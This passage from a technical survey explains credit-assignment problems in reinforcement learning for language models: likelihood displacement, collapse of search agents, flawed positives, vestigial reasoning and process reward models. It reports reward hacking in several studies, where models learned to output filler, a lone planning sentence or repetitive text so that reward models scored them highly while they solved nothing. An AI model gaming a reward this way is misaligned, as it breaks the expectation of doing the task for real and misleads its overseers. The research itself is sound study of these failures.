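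This happens because of how a model chooses its next word. The model summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has a vector of the same length for every word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the score of every other word whose vector points in that direction.

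In an invented example with two-number vectors, the first number measures negation, and "Never" has more of it than "No". The difference between them is (−0.5, −0.5), so each training step of size 1 has the following effect:

| Word | Vector | Change in score per step | Probability before | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 80% | 65% |
| Never | (1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 15% | 5% |
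| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 5% | 30% |

"No" has increased its lead over "Never", as the loss requires. But the easiest way to increase that lead was to make negative answers less likely in general, which favours "Yes". After four steps, the probability of "Yes" reaches 77%.

For longer responses, the hidden vectors along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response to get H⁺, do the same for the rejected one to get H⁻, and compute a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

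CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly, so lowering the probability of one is likely to lower the other's too. The score was tested by training separately on subsets of 512 pairs from a standard preference data set. The preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores, and gained probability where the scores were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

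### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement may often be harmless when a model learns to follow instructions, since many different responses are acceptable, but Razin and colleagues chose a task where it is harmful. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. They always ranked a refusal above a compliant response, and used a reward model to rank the pair when both refused or both complied.

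Both models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of requests. In those cases DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it had trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". On the requests used in training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training encouraged the models to be helpful, so the usual conflict between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

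The remedy was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Refusal rates then rose above their starting point, so the filter did more than reduce the amount of training. Adding supervised training on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. However, filtering wastes a lot of data. The results held when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

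The 2024 finding concerns small models and a method that uses fixed pairs of responses. In 2025, other researchers found the same effect in GRPO, where the model writes its own wrong responses.

### From pairs to groups

When rewards are only right or wrong, GRPO also amounts to comparing the right responses in a group with the wrong ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) checked whether the right ones become more likely. They had three small models write eight responses to each of a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, they made one GRPO update from the same starting parameters and measured the change in the log-probability of the right responses.

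Many right responses gained very little probability, and some lost it, particularly with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and kept only the rewards, many of the smallest gains became several times larger. The effect was worst on problems where the wrong responses were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong response listed the primes correctly, then left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised all of the response's steps equally, including the correct list of primes.

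Dropping the penalties altogether is not the answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% after ordinary GRPO and 39.8% after training only on right responses. Penalties can also help right responses, and the formula for shared parameters shows when. If one looks only at the final layer of the network, the dot product of two tokens' gradients splits into two factors:

∇ log π(z) · ∇ log π(y) = [ (e_z − p_z) · (e_y − p_y) ] × [ h_z · h_y ]

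Here h_z is the hidden vector just before token z, and p_z is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible token at that point. The list e_z has a 1 for token z and a 0 for every other token, so e_z − p_z is the model's prediction error. The first factor compares the errors, and the second measures how similar the two contexts are.

When a right response and a wrong one reach similar contexts and continue with the same token, the first factor is positive, so penalizing that token in the wrong response also makes it less likely in the right one. If they continue with different tokens, the first factor is usually negative, and the penalty makes the right response more likely. A good training method should therefore penalize the wrong response where it diverges from the right one, and not penalize the tokens they share.

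Deng and colleagues built a method called NTHR on this. For each token in a wrong response, it adds up these products over all tokens of the right responses in the same group. It then reduces the penalty on tokens whose total exceeds a threshold. In the primes problem, the tokens with high totals included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are all part of the correct reasoning. In the one-update test, NTHR raised the likelihood of right responses on every problem shown, and raised it far more than removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens did.

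The effect on accuracy was smaller. Average scores on the five benchmarks were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO, in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Some of these gains came from very few problems. In the model with the 0.8-point gain, one extra AIME problem out of 30 contributed 0.7 points. The 2.4-point gain came almost entirely from a set where the model solved five more problems out of 40. The evidence that NTHR reduces displacement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reducing displacement makes models better at mathematics.

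### How search agents collapse

Displacement does far more damage to models that use a search engine. Search-R1, a training set-up that Jin and colleagues published in 2025, lets a model write a query, read the results, and then search again or answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, the reward often rises for a while and then falls abruptly. Other research groups saw the same with similar systems.

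Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models this way, the base and instruction-tuned versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model sampled five responses per question, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and received three passages per search. Training updated each model only on the text it wrote, not on the retrieved passages. The reward fell to zero within 300 steps for all four models.

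In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the collapse happened in three phases. At first, the reward rose but the likelihood of right responses hardly changed. From about step 60 to step 120, their likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradients, which set the size of each update, remained stable. Monitoring only the reward would not have revealed this decline. After step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and the reward began to drop.

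Tests of single updates, like those on mathematics problems, showed the same acceleration. By steps 120 to 140, one GRPO update made right responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

Entropy also changed in the 3-billion-parameter models, rising slowly at first and then surging just before the collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It equals the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the token chosen. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33, and at 50% each it is 0.69. Response length and the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant over the same period, so they can't account for the surge.

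The text itself deteriorated. The model was asked for the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss. One response began with a long stretch of meaningless words before the model searched, and it then answered "The first-person narrator" instead of "Sam-I-Am". In another response, the model searched once and answered correctly.

### Why the penalties dominate

According to Deng and colleagues, penalties on wrong responses outweigh the rewards for right ones only when the wrong responses are both unlikely and similar to the right ones. Each condition corresponds to a factor in the formula above.

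An unlikely token produces a large prediction error and therefore a large update. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, and a right and a wrong response both use the same one. If the model gave that word a probability of 90% in each case, the first factor is 0.02. At 50%, it is 0.5, or 25 times as large. In the search experiments, wrong responses were consistently less likely than right ones after step 80. Search results contributed to this because they differ from text the model would write itself. In a test on 50 questions, each additional round of search made the model's own text less likely.

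The same condition explains why the decline reinforces itself. As the likelihood of responses falls, the model samples more unlikely text, the penalties on that text have larger effects, and likelihood falls further. GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds to this because it enlarges the penalty on a wrong response when wrong responses are rare, so the penalty for each mistake grows as the model improves.

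Right and wrong responses also become more similar during training, because models learn to search correctly before they learn to answer correctly. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right response. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a correct search, which GRPO penalised along with the answer. When asked who won the 2015 grand final of the National Rugby League in Australia, the model searched for nearly the same words in two responses and found the same main article. GRPO rewarded the response that answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and penalised the whole of the one that answered "North Queensland", including its search.

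The 60% figure doesn't by itself explain the collapse, though. GRPO also rewards the same search whenever a right answer follows, and in the earlier example of a search query the rewards and penalties averaged out correctly. They can even cancel exactly, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all five responses began with identical tokens, the update used here would at first change the likelihood of those tokens only through the effects of other text. Those effects probably cause the harm. Rewards and penalties don't cancel token by token when the five queries have the same meaning but different wording, and a large penalty on unlikely text later in a response can make similar earlier text less likely.

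The timing fits this account. At first, the opening search had a higher likelihood than the text that followed the results. Its likelihood then fell faster, dropping below that of the later text at around step 110, when about half of wrong responses began with a correct search. A direct test would be to remove the penalty from these correct searches alone and check whether the model still collapses.

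### A penalty on falling likelihood

The remedy that Deng and colleagues proposed, LLDS, leaves GRPO's credit as it is and adds a penalty when the likelihood of a good response falls. It works on actions, where an action is everything that the model writes between two sets of search results:

1. The program selects the responses with an advantage of zero or more. These are the right responses and those from groups in which every response got the same reward.
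2. For each action in them, it compares the log-probability of every token before and after the update.
3. If the action as a whole has become less likely, the program adds up the losses of the tokens that fell. If the action has become more likely, it adds nothing.
4. It divides the total by the number of tokens, multiplies the result by a constant, usually 0.2, and adds it to GRPO's loss.

Suppose the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The action's total log-probability falls by 0.3, so the two falling tokens together incur a penalty of 0.4 before the division. If the second token had gained 0.5 instead, the total would have risen and there would be no penalty. Variants that applied the penalty to every falling token, or only when the whole response became less likely, did slightly worse.

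In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training without the penalty collapsed around step 200. A constant of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and 0.2 prevented it for the 500 steps shown. The other three models also trained stably with LLDS.

The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions. The GRPO and PPO scores come from the original Search-R1 experiments, and the GRPO scores are for the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) before collapse.

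| Model | PPO | GRPO, best before collapse | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.483 |

Using the best checkpoint raises GRPO's score, since a collapsed model would score almost nothing. But the models trained with LLDS could keep learning after GRPO had failed, so some of the gain may come from longer training rather than from better updates at the same stage. Separating the two effects would require comparing the models after the same number of steps, before the collapse.

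For Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a modified version of LLDS reached 0.440. With plain GRPO or LLDS, this model always searched exactly once, which is not enough for questions that combine facts from several articles. The modified version gives answer tokens less protection while the model averages fewer than two searches per question, so training pushes it less towards answering early. The average then rose above two. Scores on questions that need several facts rose from 0.240 to 0.372, while scores on simpler questions rose only from 0.520 to 0.530. The improvement from 0.360 to 0.440 therefore came mostly from the model learning to search more than once, and is little evidence about stability.

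(The relative gain over GRPO is 41%. Deng and colleagues report 45.2%, which matches a lower baseline of 0.303 from a model trained on only one of the two data sets.)

LLDS also raised the score of a small Llama model from 0.212 to 0.374. That model had a different problem, because GRPO had trained it to answer without searching.

### Other explanations for the collapse

One rival explanation is that the software causes the problem. Training systems usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. These errors matter most for unlikely tokens, where a small absolute difference in probability can be a large relative one.

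Another explanation comes from Xue and colleagues, who developed SimpleTIR, a system for training models to use tools over several turns. They attribute the collapse to very unlikely wrong responses that produce extreme probability ratios. GRPO's clipping does not prevent these ratios, because it limits a penalized token's ratio only when the ratio falls. Suppose a token in a wrong response had a probability of 0.001 when the model sampled it and 0.01 by the time of an update. Its ratio is 10, so GRPO multiplies the penalty by 10, and a few such tokens can dominate the update.

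Deng and colleagues object that neither explanation accounts for why PPO, which uses the same clipping, remains comparatively stable in the same set-up. They add that likelihood and reward begin to decline before the gradients explode. This timing is good evidence that extreme ratios do not start the decline, but weaker evidence against the software explanation, because small mismatches could also cause a slow decline.

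PPO's stability is also hard to explain with the displacement account. With λ = 1, PPO also penalises a good search that precedes a wrong answer, and it updates the same shared parameters. Its critic may help by giving each position its own baseline, but PPO and GRPO also scale their advantages differently, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

LLDS's success shows that preventing the fall in likelihood prevents the collapse. This is consistent with displacement being the cause, but a penalty on falling likelihood would also counteract drift caused by mismatched software. The three explanations are also compatible. Displacement may make the model's text less likely, and mismatches and extreme ratios do the most damage when text is unlikely. Repeating the experiment with matched software would show how much of the slow decline remains.

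### Credit for each turn

A more direct way to stop penalising good searches is to give each of a search agent's turns its own credit. StepSearch rewards a query when its results resemble reference documents, which must be available, and subtracts credit for redundant results. CriticSearch uses a separate model to judge each search after the fact, so it needs that model to be reliable. Tree-GRPO generates several continuations from the same point and compares their results, which requires generating more text.

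In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, StepSearch scored 0.311 with 3-billion-parameter models and 0.382 with 7-billion-parameter ones, and Tree-GRPO scored 0.424 and 0.439. GRPO with LLDS, which doesn't use turn-level credit, scored 0.441 and 0.483 at best. CriticSearch reported results only for questions that combine several facts, where it scored 0.343 and 0.384, compared with 0.383 and 0.426 for LLDS. Stable training evidently helped at least as much on this task as more precise credit. But the figures come from different research groups' training runs, and the two approaches could be combined.

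Two methods from August and September 2026 divide credit among turns on other tasks. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FACTOR, which first sets each action's credit and then spreads it over the action's tokens. To estimate the credit for each action, the program returns the environment to two intermediate points in each attempt and runs the model four times from each. A small critic learns from these results to predict the value of every other point. As in VinePPO, an action's credit is the difference between the values before and after it. A good action can therefore receive credit even in a failed attempt, and the credits still add up to the advantage of the whole attempt.

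Within each action, FACTOR weights credit towards the tokens whose probability changes most favourably when the model is told what the action led to. The weights are never negative and average 1, so they cannot change how much credit the action gets. The loss averages over the tokens within each action before averaging over actions, so long actions don't count more than short ones.

Ma and colleagues tested FACTOR with a 7-billion-parameter model in three simulated environments. ALFWorld contains household tasks and ScienceWorld contains simple science experiments, both with a limit of 50 turns per attempt. WebShop is an online shop with a limit of 15 turns. The main comparison method, SERL, weights tokens in a similar way but gives every action the same overall credit. The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs.

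| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| FACTOR, same credit for every action | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR, same credit for every token in an action | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |
| FACTOR, credits shuffled | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |

Giving each action separate credit added 1.9 to 3.5 points. Shuffling the action credits lowered success by 4 points in ScienceWorld but did not lower it in WebShop. Which action gets which credit seems to matter less in WebShop, perhaps because attempts there are shorter. Giving SERL the same computing time as FACTOR closed only a small part of the gap between them.

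The critic correctly classified actions as helpful or harmful in 84% of cases, measured against a larger sample of continuations. The critics in the TPPO experiments were right about half the time on long mathematical solutions. The comparison is rough, but opening the right drawer or buying the wrong product probably changes the chance of success more clearly than a few lines of algebra do. FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, although total training time rises by only 25%. It also needs an environment that a program can restore to an earlier state.

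*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, a method that needs neither a critic nor extra continuations. It builds on GiGPO, which finds steps where the model saw exactly the same observation in several attempts, such as the same web page, and compares the rewards that followed. This gives each step its own advantage, but that advantage is noisy when there are few matches, and the same observation can follow different histories. GiGPO therefore adds the step's advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt in a fixed proportion.

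GACA takes more of a response's credit from the step comparison when the response was more surprising. It divides the average −log p of the response's tokens by the average for all responses in the same attempt to get c. The step's own advantage gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1, and the attempt's advantage gets the rest. A response of average surprise therefore gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and one twice as surprising gets all of it. The rationale is that surprising responses tend to occur where the model could plausibly have done something else. In a check on 64 situations, the model chose differently more often where the surprise score was higher.

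With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA succeeded in 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks. Using only the attempt's advantage gave 85.9%, using only the step's gave 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture gave 93.1%. When the researchers assigned the surprise scores to steps at random, success fell to 88.5%. This is odd, because random weights with the same average should behave much like a fixed weight of 0.75, which gave 92.4%. Some of these differences may therefore be due to chance. The 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint of one training run, and the final checkpoint reached 96.1%.

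The two methods' scores aren't comparable. Even the published ALFWorld results for GiGPO that the two studies cite for comparison with their 7-billion-parameter models range from 83.9% to 95.6%, depending on the software version and how the results were averaged. Neither study trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, so it is unknown whether either method would prevent the collapse seen with Search-R1.

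Turn-level credit should reduce some of the pressure on correct responses, since a correct search would no longer be penalized for a wrong answer. Penalties would still spread through shared parameters. In the rugby example, exact credit for each turn would penalize only "North Queensland" and not the search, but the right answer begins with the same two words. To avoid making those words less likely, training would have to penalize only the decision to stop after them, or keep the likelihood of the right answer from falling, as LLDS does.

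## Right answers reached by wrong steps, and rewards for each step

Giving one score to a whole response also causes the opposite error. When the final answer is right, training rewards everything before it, including mistakes that didn't matter, lucky guesses, and sentences that made no difference. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "flawed positive" for a response that has a right answer but at least one logically invalid step.

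Ding and colleagues had three models solve mathematics problems and used a fourth, Qwen3-32B, to check the solutions with right answers for invalid steps. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of them. The share was highest on problems that a model seldom solved. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still came from flawed reasoning.

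These figures are rough because the judge also makes mistakes. Ding and colleagues tested several models as judges, and many caught most flawed solutions but also rejected sound ones, often over trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Larger models were more accurate.

Whether a flawed positive is a credit assignment error depends on why the answer came out right. Suppose a slip in algebra cuts the chance of a right answer from 60% to 20%. If a second slip cancels it, the update on that response makes both slips more likely. With enough samples, training still makes the first slip less likely, as with the bad search queries earlier.

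A model can learn to guess even when credit is assigned correctly. Suppose it has a 30% chance of completing a derivation correctly, but a 50% chance of being right if it guesses from a pattern in small cases. Guessing earns more reward on average, so any problem is with the score, not the credit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, counts a right answer with flawed steps as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

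The steady 30% suggests that many of the flaws did little harm or even helped the model, since training should gradually remove steps that lower the chance of a right answer. But an improving model also starts solving harder problems, where flawed solutions are more common, which could hide progress on the easier ones.

Ding and colleagues also tried giving flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher AIME score. Early in training, a model's flawed solutions to hard problems may be the only ones that reach the right answer. Later, rewarding them seems to limit both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning.

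### Text that has stopped helping

A step can also be useless without being wrong. The 2025 LessWrong forum essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a reasoning model writes may be left over from earlier in its training, as a vestigial organ is left over from evolution. Its main example is a task that Andy Arditi and colleagues studied, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns a reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians.

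Early in training, the model's decision depends on its written reasoning. The model is more likely to approve a loan if it mentions that the applicant is Canadian, so training reinforces the mention. Training also teaches the model to use the applicant's nationality directly when it writes the decision. The written reasoning then no longer affects the reward, but training doesn't remove it, because text that doesn't change the chance of success has an average advantage of zero.

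The essay says that a model may learn text because it was correlated with success, not because it caused success. With an exact policy gradient, correlation and causation are harder to separate than this suggests. The model picks each token at random, given the text so far, so if responses succeed more often after one token than after another from the same point, the choice of token caused the difference by changing what the model wrote next. Text that merely accompanies success can become more likely only through chance, a biased estimator or shared parameters. The essay's argument is stronger for text that once helped and no longer does.

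Another example is a loan task whose hidden rule is to approve only applicants with negative net income. A model that discusses income will usually make the wrong decision, because it takes a high income as a reason to approve. A model that instead discusses the applicant's master's degree, which is irrelevant, does better at first because it isn't drawn towards the wrong rule. Across several rules, Arditi and colleagues found that training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if they accompanied right decisions at the start, and to reduce them if they accompanied wrong ones. This is evidence that early usefulness shapes what the model writes later, but it doesn't show that the text has become useless.

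Arditi tested this in a small experiment that forced the trained loan model to give its decision without any reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. Arditi concludes that the model can do most of the task without written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

But the error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%. There are only two possible decisions, so if they are equally common, guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The experiment can't show whether this happened because the model needed the reasoning or because the format was new to it. Briefly training the model to decide immediately would help separate these explanations. The essay presents its account as a hypothesis that needs further experiments.

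One reader objected that a length penalty would probably remove most vestigial text. The essay's author agreed but was wary of such a penalty, because it could encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

Many other reasoning models interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that, in several model families, removing the internal signal behind these interruptions roughly halved their number without changing accuracy. At least some of this text is therefore unnecessary in the finished model, although the interruptions that remained may have been the useful ones. The result also doesn't show whether the text helped earlier in training.

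Useless text may have other causes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 models sometimes write unreadable passages, while the model they were trained from almost never does. The possible explanations it lists include vestigial reasoning and unstable training.

### How steps get their labels

A process reward model is meant to reward good steps directly. Given a problem and a solution, it scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers need many solutions with a label for every step. The labels come from people or from sampled continuations.

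*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used people to mark the correctness of each step in a large set of mathematical solutions. These labels became the data set PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) used no human labels. Instead, a model continued each partial solution several times, and the latest step was labelled according to how often the continuations reached the known answer. VinePPO estimates values in a similar way.

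Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Labelers who judge only whether a step is correct also have no reason to mark down a true but useless sentence. In addition, the labeled solutions were written before training, and reinforcement learning changes how the model writes. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model with fixed parameters becomes less accurate as training proceeds.

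Sampling measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. The table gives invented figures for three steps, with eight continuations from each.

| Step | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that at least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step in an easy problem | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Correct step in a hard problem | 5% | 34% |
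| Mistake that the model can often repair or guess its way past | 40% | 98% |

If a step's label is the share of its sampled continuations that succeed, the mistake averages 0.40 and the correct step in the hard problem averages 0.05. A rule that accepts a step if any continuation succeeds also favours the mistake. More samples would make the shares more precise, but the mistake would still score higher. Sampled labels therefore still include the flawed positives that step rewards are supposed to prevent.

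Process reward models first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and tested it on 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the solution with the best step scores 62.6%. Much of the earlier work scored a solution by its weakest step, on the view that one bad step invalidates an argument.

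Training a model on the scores is riskier than using them to choose among its solutions. Choosing only selects from what the model already writes, while training changes the model to produce whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything in the labelled data. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in its work on R1.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

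Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, so each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the problems with step rewards. The next table, again with invented scores, compares the sum of the step scores with the lowest one.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
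| Solution with a mistake | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| The same mistake after five filler steps | 0.9 five times, then 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Filler only | 0.9 five times | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The five filler steps, which might restate the problem or announce a plan, add 4.5 to the sum, so a padded wrong solution earns far more than a short correct one. They don't raise the lowest score. But using the lowest score also has a weakness. In the last row, a response that never attempts the problem gets the highest mark in that column because it contains no bad steps.

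Some process reward models estimate the chance of success at each point, so their scores are values rather than advantages. Adding these scores across steps counts the same progress again at every step. If five filler steps leave the chance of success at 0.9, the changes in value add up to zero, which is the credit those steps deserve. RED avoids the double counting by using the change in a reward model's score. Other process reward models only score whether each step is correct, and adding their scores rewards the model for the number of correct steps it writes.

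Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, approximates the lowest score by multiplying each step's score r by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

PURE sets the constant T to 0.1. For scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the middle step gets 99.7% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to 0.102. The rest of the training code can still add rewards as before. Each step up to and including the worst one gets almost the same return, and later steps get almost none. PURE therefore loses much of the detail in the step scores, because good steps before a mistake get about as much blame as the mistake itself.

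In one of the paper's training examples, a nine-step response began with three planning steps, followed by a solution with errors. The process reward model can give negative scores to wrong steps. Adding the scores gave the planning steps positive credit, from +2.54 for the first to +0.82 for the third, and gave all six solution steps negative credit, so the easiest way for the language model to increase its reward was to plan and never solve anything. With the weighted scores, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most negative credit.

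They trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding verified answers for some problems did not prevent this. The table shows the averages for the other methods, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | Lowest step score only | Lowest step score, plus a verifier on 10% of problems |
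|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as the verifier-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH. However, each training step takes more computing because the process reward model has to read every response.

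Nearly all of the 53.3 score's lead over the verifier comes from one set of 40 competition problems, where the model solved nine more. Across the other four benchmarks, the average lead is only 0.6 points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence because its gain of 3.8 points is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

Using the lowest score delayed the failure of training without a verifier but did not prevent it. At about training step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, as expected from the filler row in the earlier table. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it could not detect that no solution would follow.

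The baseline caused another failure in an alternative design, in which Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score from every step. If two responses each have a total score of 0.5 and 0.1 is subtracted per step, a ten-step response ends with −0.5 and a one-step response ends with +0.4. The model learned to write a single enormous step, which left the process reward model with nothing to compare. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead, scaled by the maximum response length, removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

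Verifying final answers did not prevent collapse in every run either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates. They attribute the collapse to rewarding these solutions, but wrong responses also became more repetitive at about the same time, so the timing doesn't establish the cause. Giving the repetitive solutions no reward helped little, because the model then produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

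### When the scores rise and the answers don't

Two studies from 2026 trained models directly on the scores of published process reward models. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) multiplied each response's step scores together to get a single reward for GRPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained this way scored 31.16% on GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for a model trained with a verifier. These figures come from two separately trained models, although *Checking the Checkers* lists the result as a drop from one to the other.

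At 7 billion parameters, the gap almost disappeared (92.00% against 92.33%). This may not be due to size, because the larger model's training also updated only a small set of added weights and allowed responses four times as long. The choice of process reward model also mattered. When training used the multiplied scores, replacing Qwen's model with *Math-Shepherd* raised the result on 500 MATH problems from 14.2% to 36.2%.

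Agrawal and colleagues compared wrong answers that scored high with wrong answers that scored low. The high-scoring ones were longer, had more steps and used certain stock words more often. One described the shapes in a geometry problem in orderly numbered steps. Multiplying the step scores does little to discourage extra steps once a model has learned to write steps that score close to 1. Ten steps at 0.9 give a product of 0.35, but ten at 0.99 give 0.90.

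In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on problems from the 2024 AIME, again with no reward for right answers. In one run, a process reward model from the company Skywork estimated the chance of success at each step, and its score for the last step was the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out what the reward model was responding to, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics:

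| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, after rephrasing | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. This remaining gain could come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as the order of the steps or the amount of detail.

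The second run used Qwen's process reward model, with the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The language model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. The reward model was trained to find mistakes, and this sentence received a high score because it contains none.

Tests before training had given mixed results for both reward models. Rephrasing ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, which suggested that wording wouldn't matter much. But deleting the question and scoring the solution alone lowered the average score by just 0.07 for Qwen's model and 0.20 for a larger version of Skywork's, so both could give high scores with little reference to the problem. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. Qwen's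 model resisted this attack, but ordinary training exposed a weakness that the search had missed.

AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. It could seldom have earned a reward by solving them, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on problems the model can solve. But step scores would be most useful on hard problems, where a verifier gives no guidance.

### Where step rewards have helped

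In the *VeriGate* study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every response in the group wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data. GRPO could learn nothing from these groups. VeriGate uses step scores only for them. It applies ordinary GRPO to groups that mix right and wrong responses, and does nothing when all the responses are right.

For a group of wrong responses, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the resulting advantages don't change if every total rises by the same amount. But if a style of writing adds 0.1 to every step's score, the total for a step with nine steps after it rises by 1.0, while the last step's total rises by only 0.1. The proof doesn't cover that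 case, and the method can still favour filler.

The experiments suggest that restricting the step scores matters more than how the method combines them. The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | GSM8K | 500 MATH problems | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
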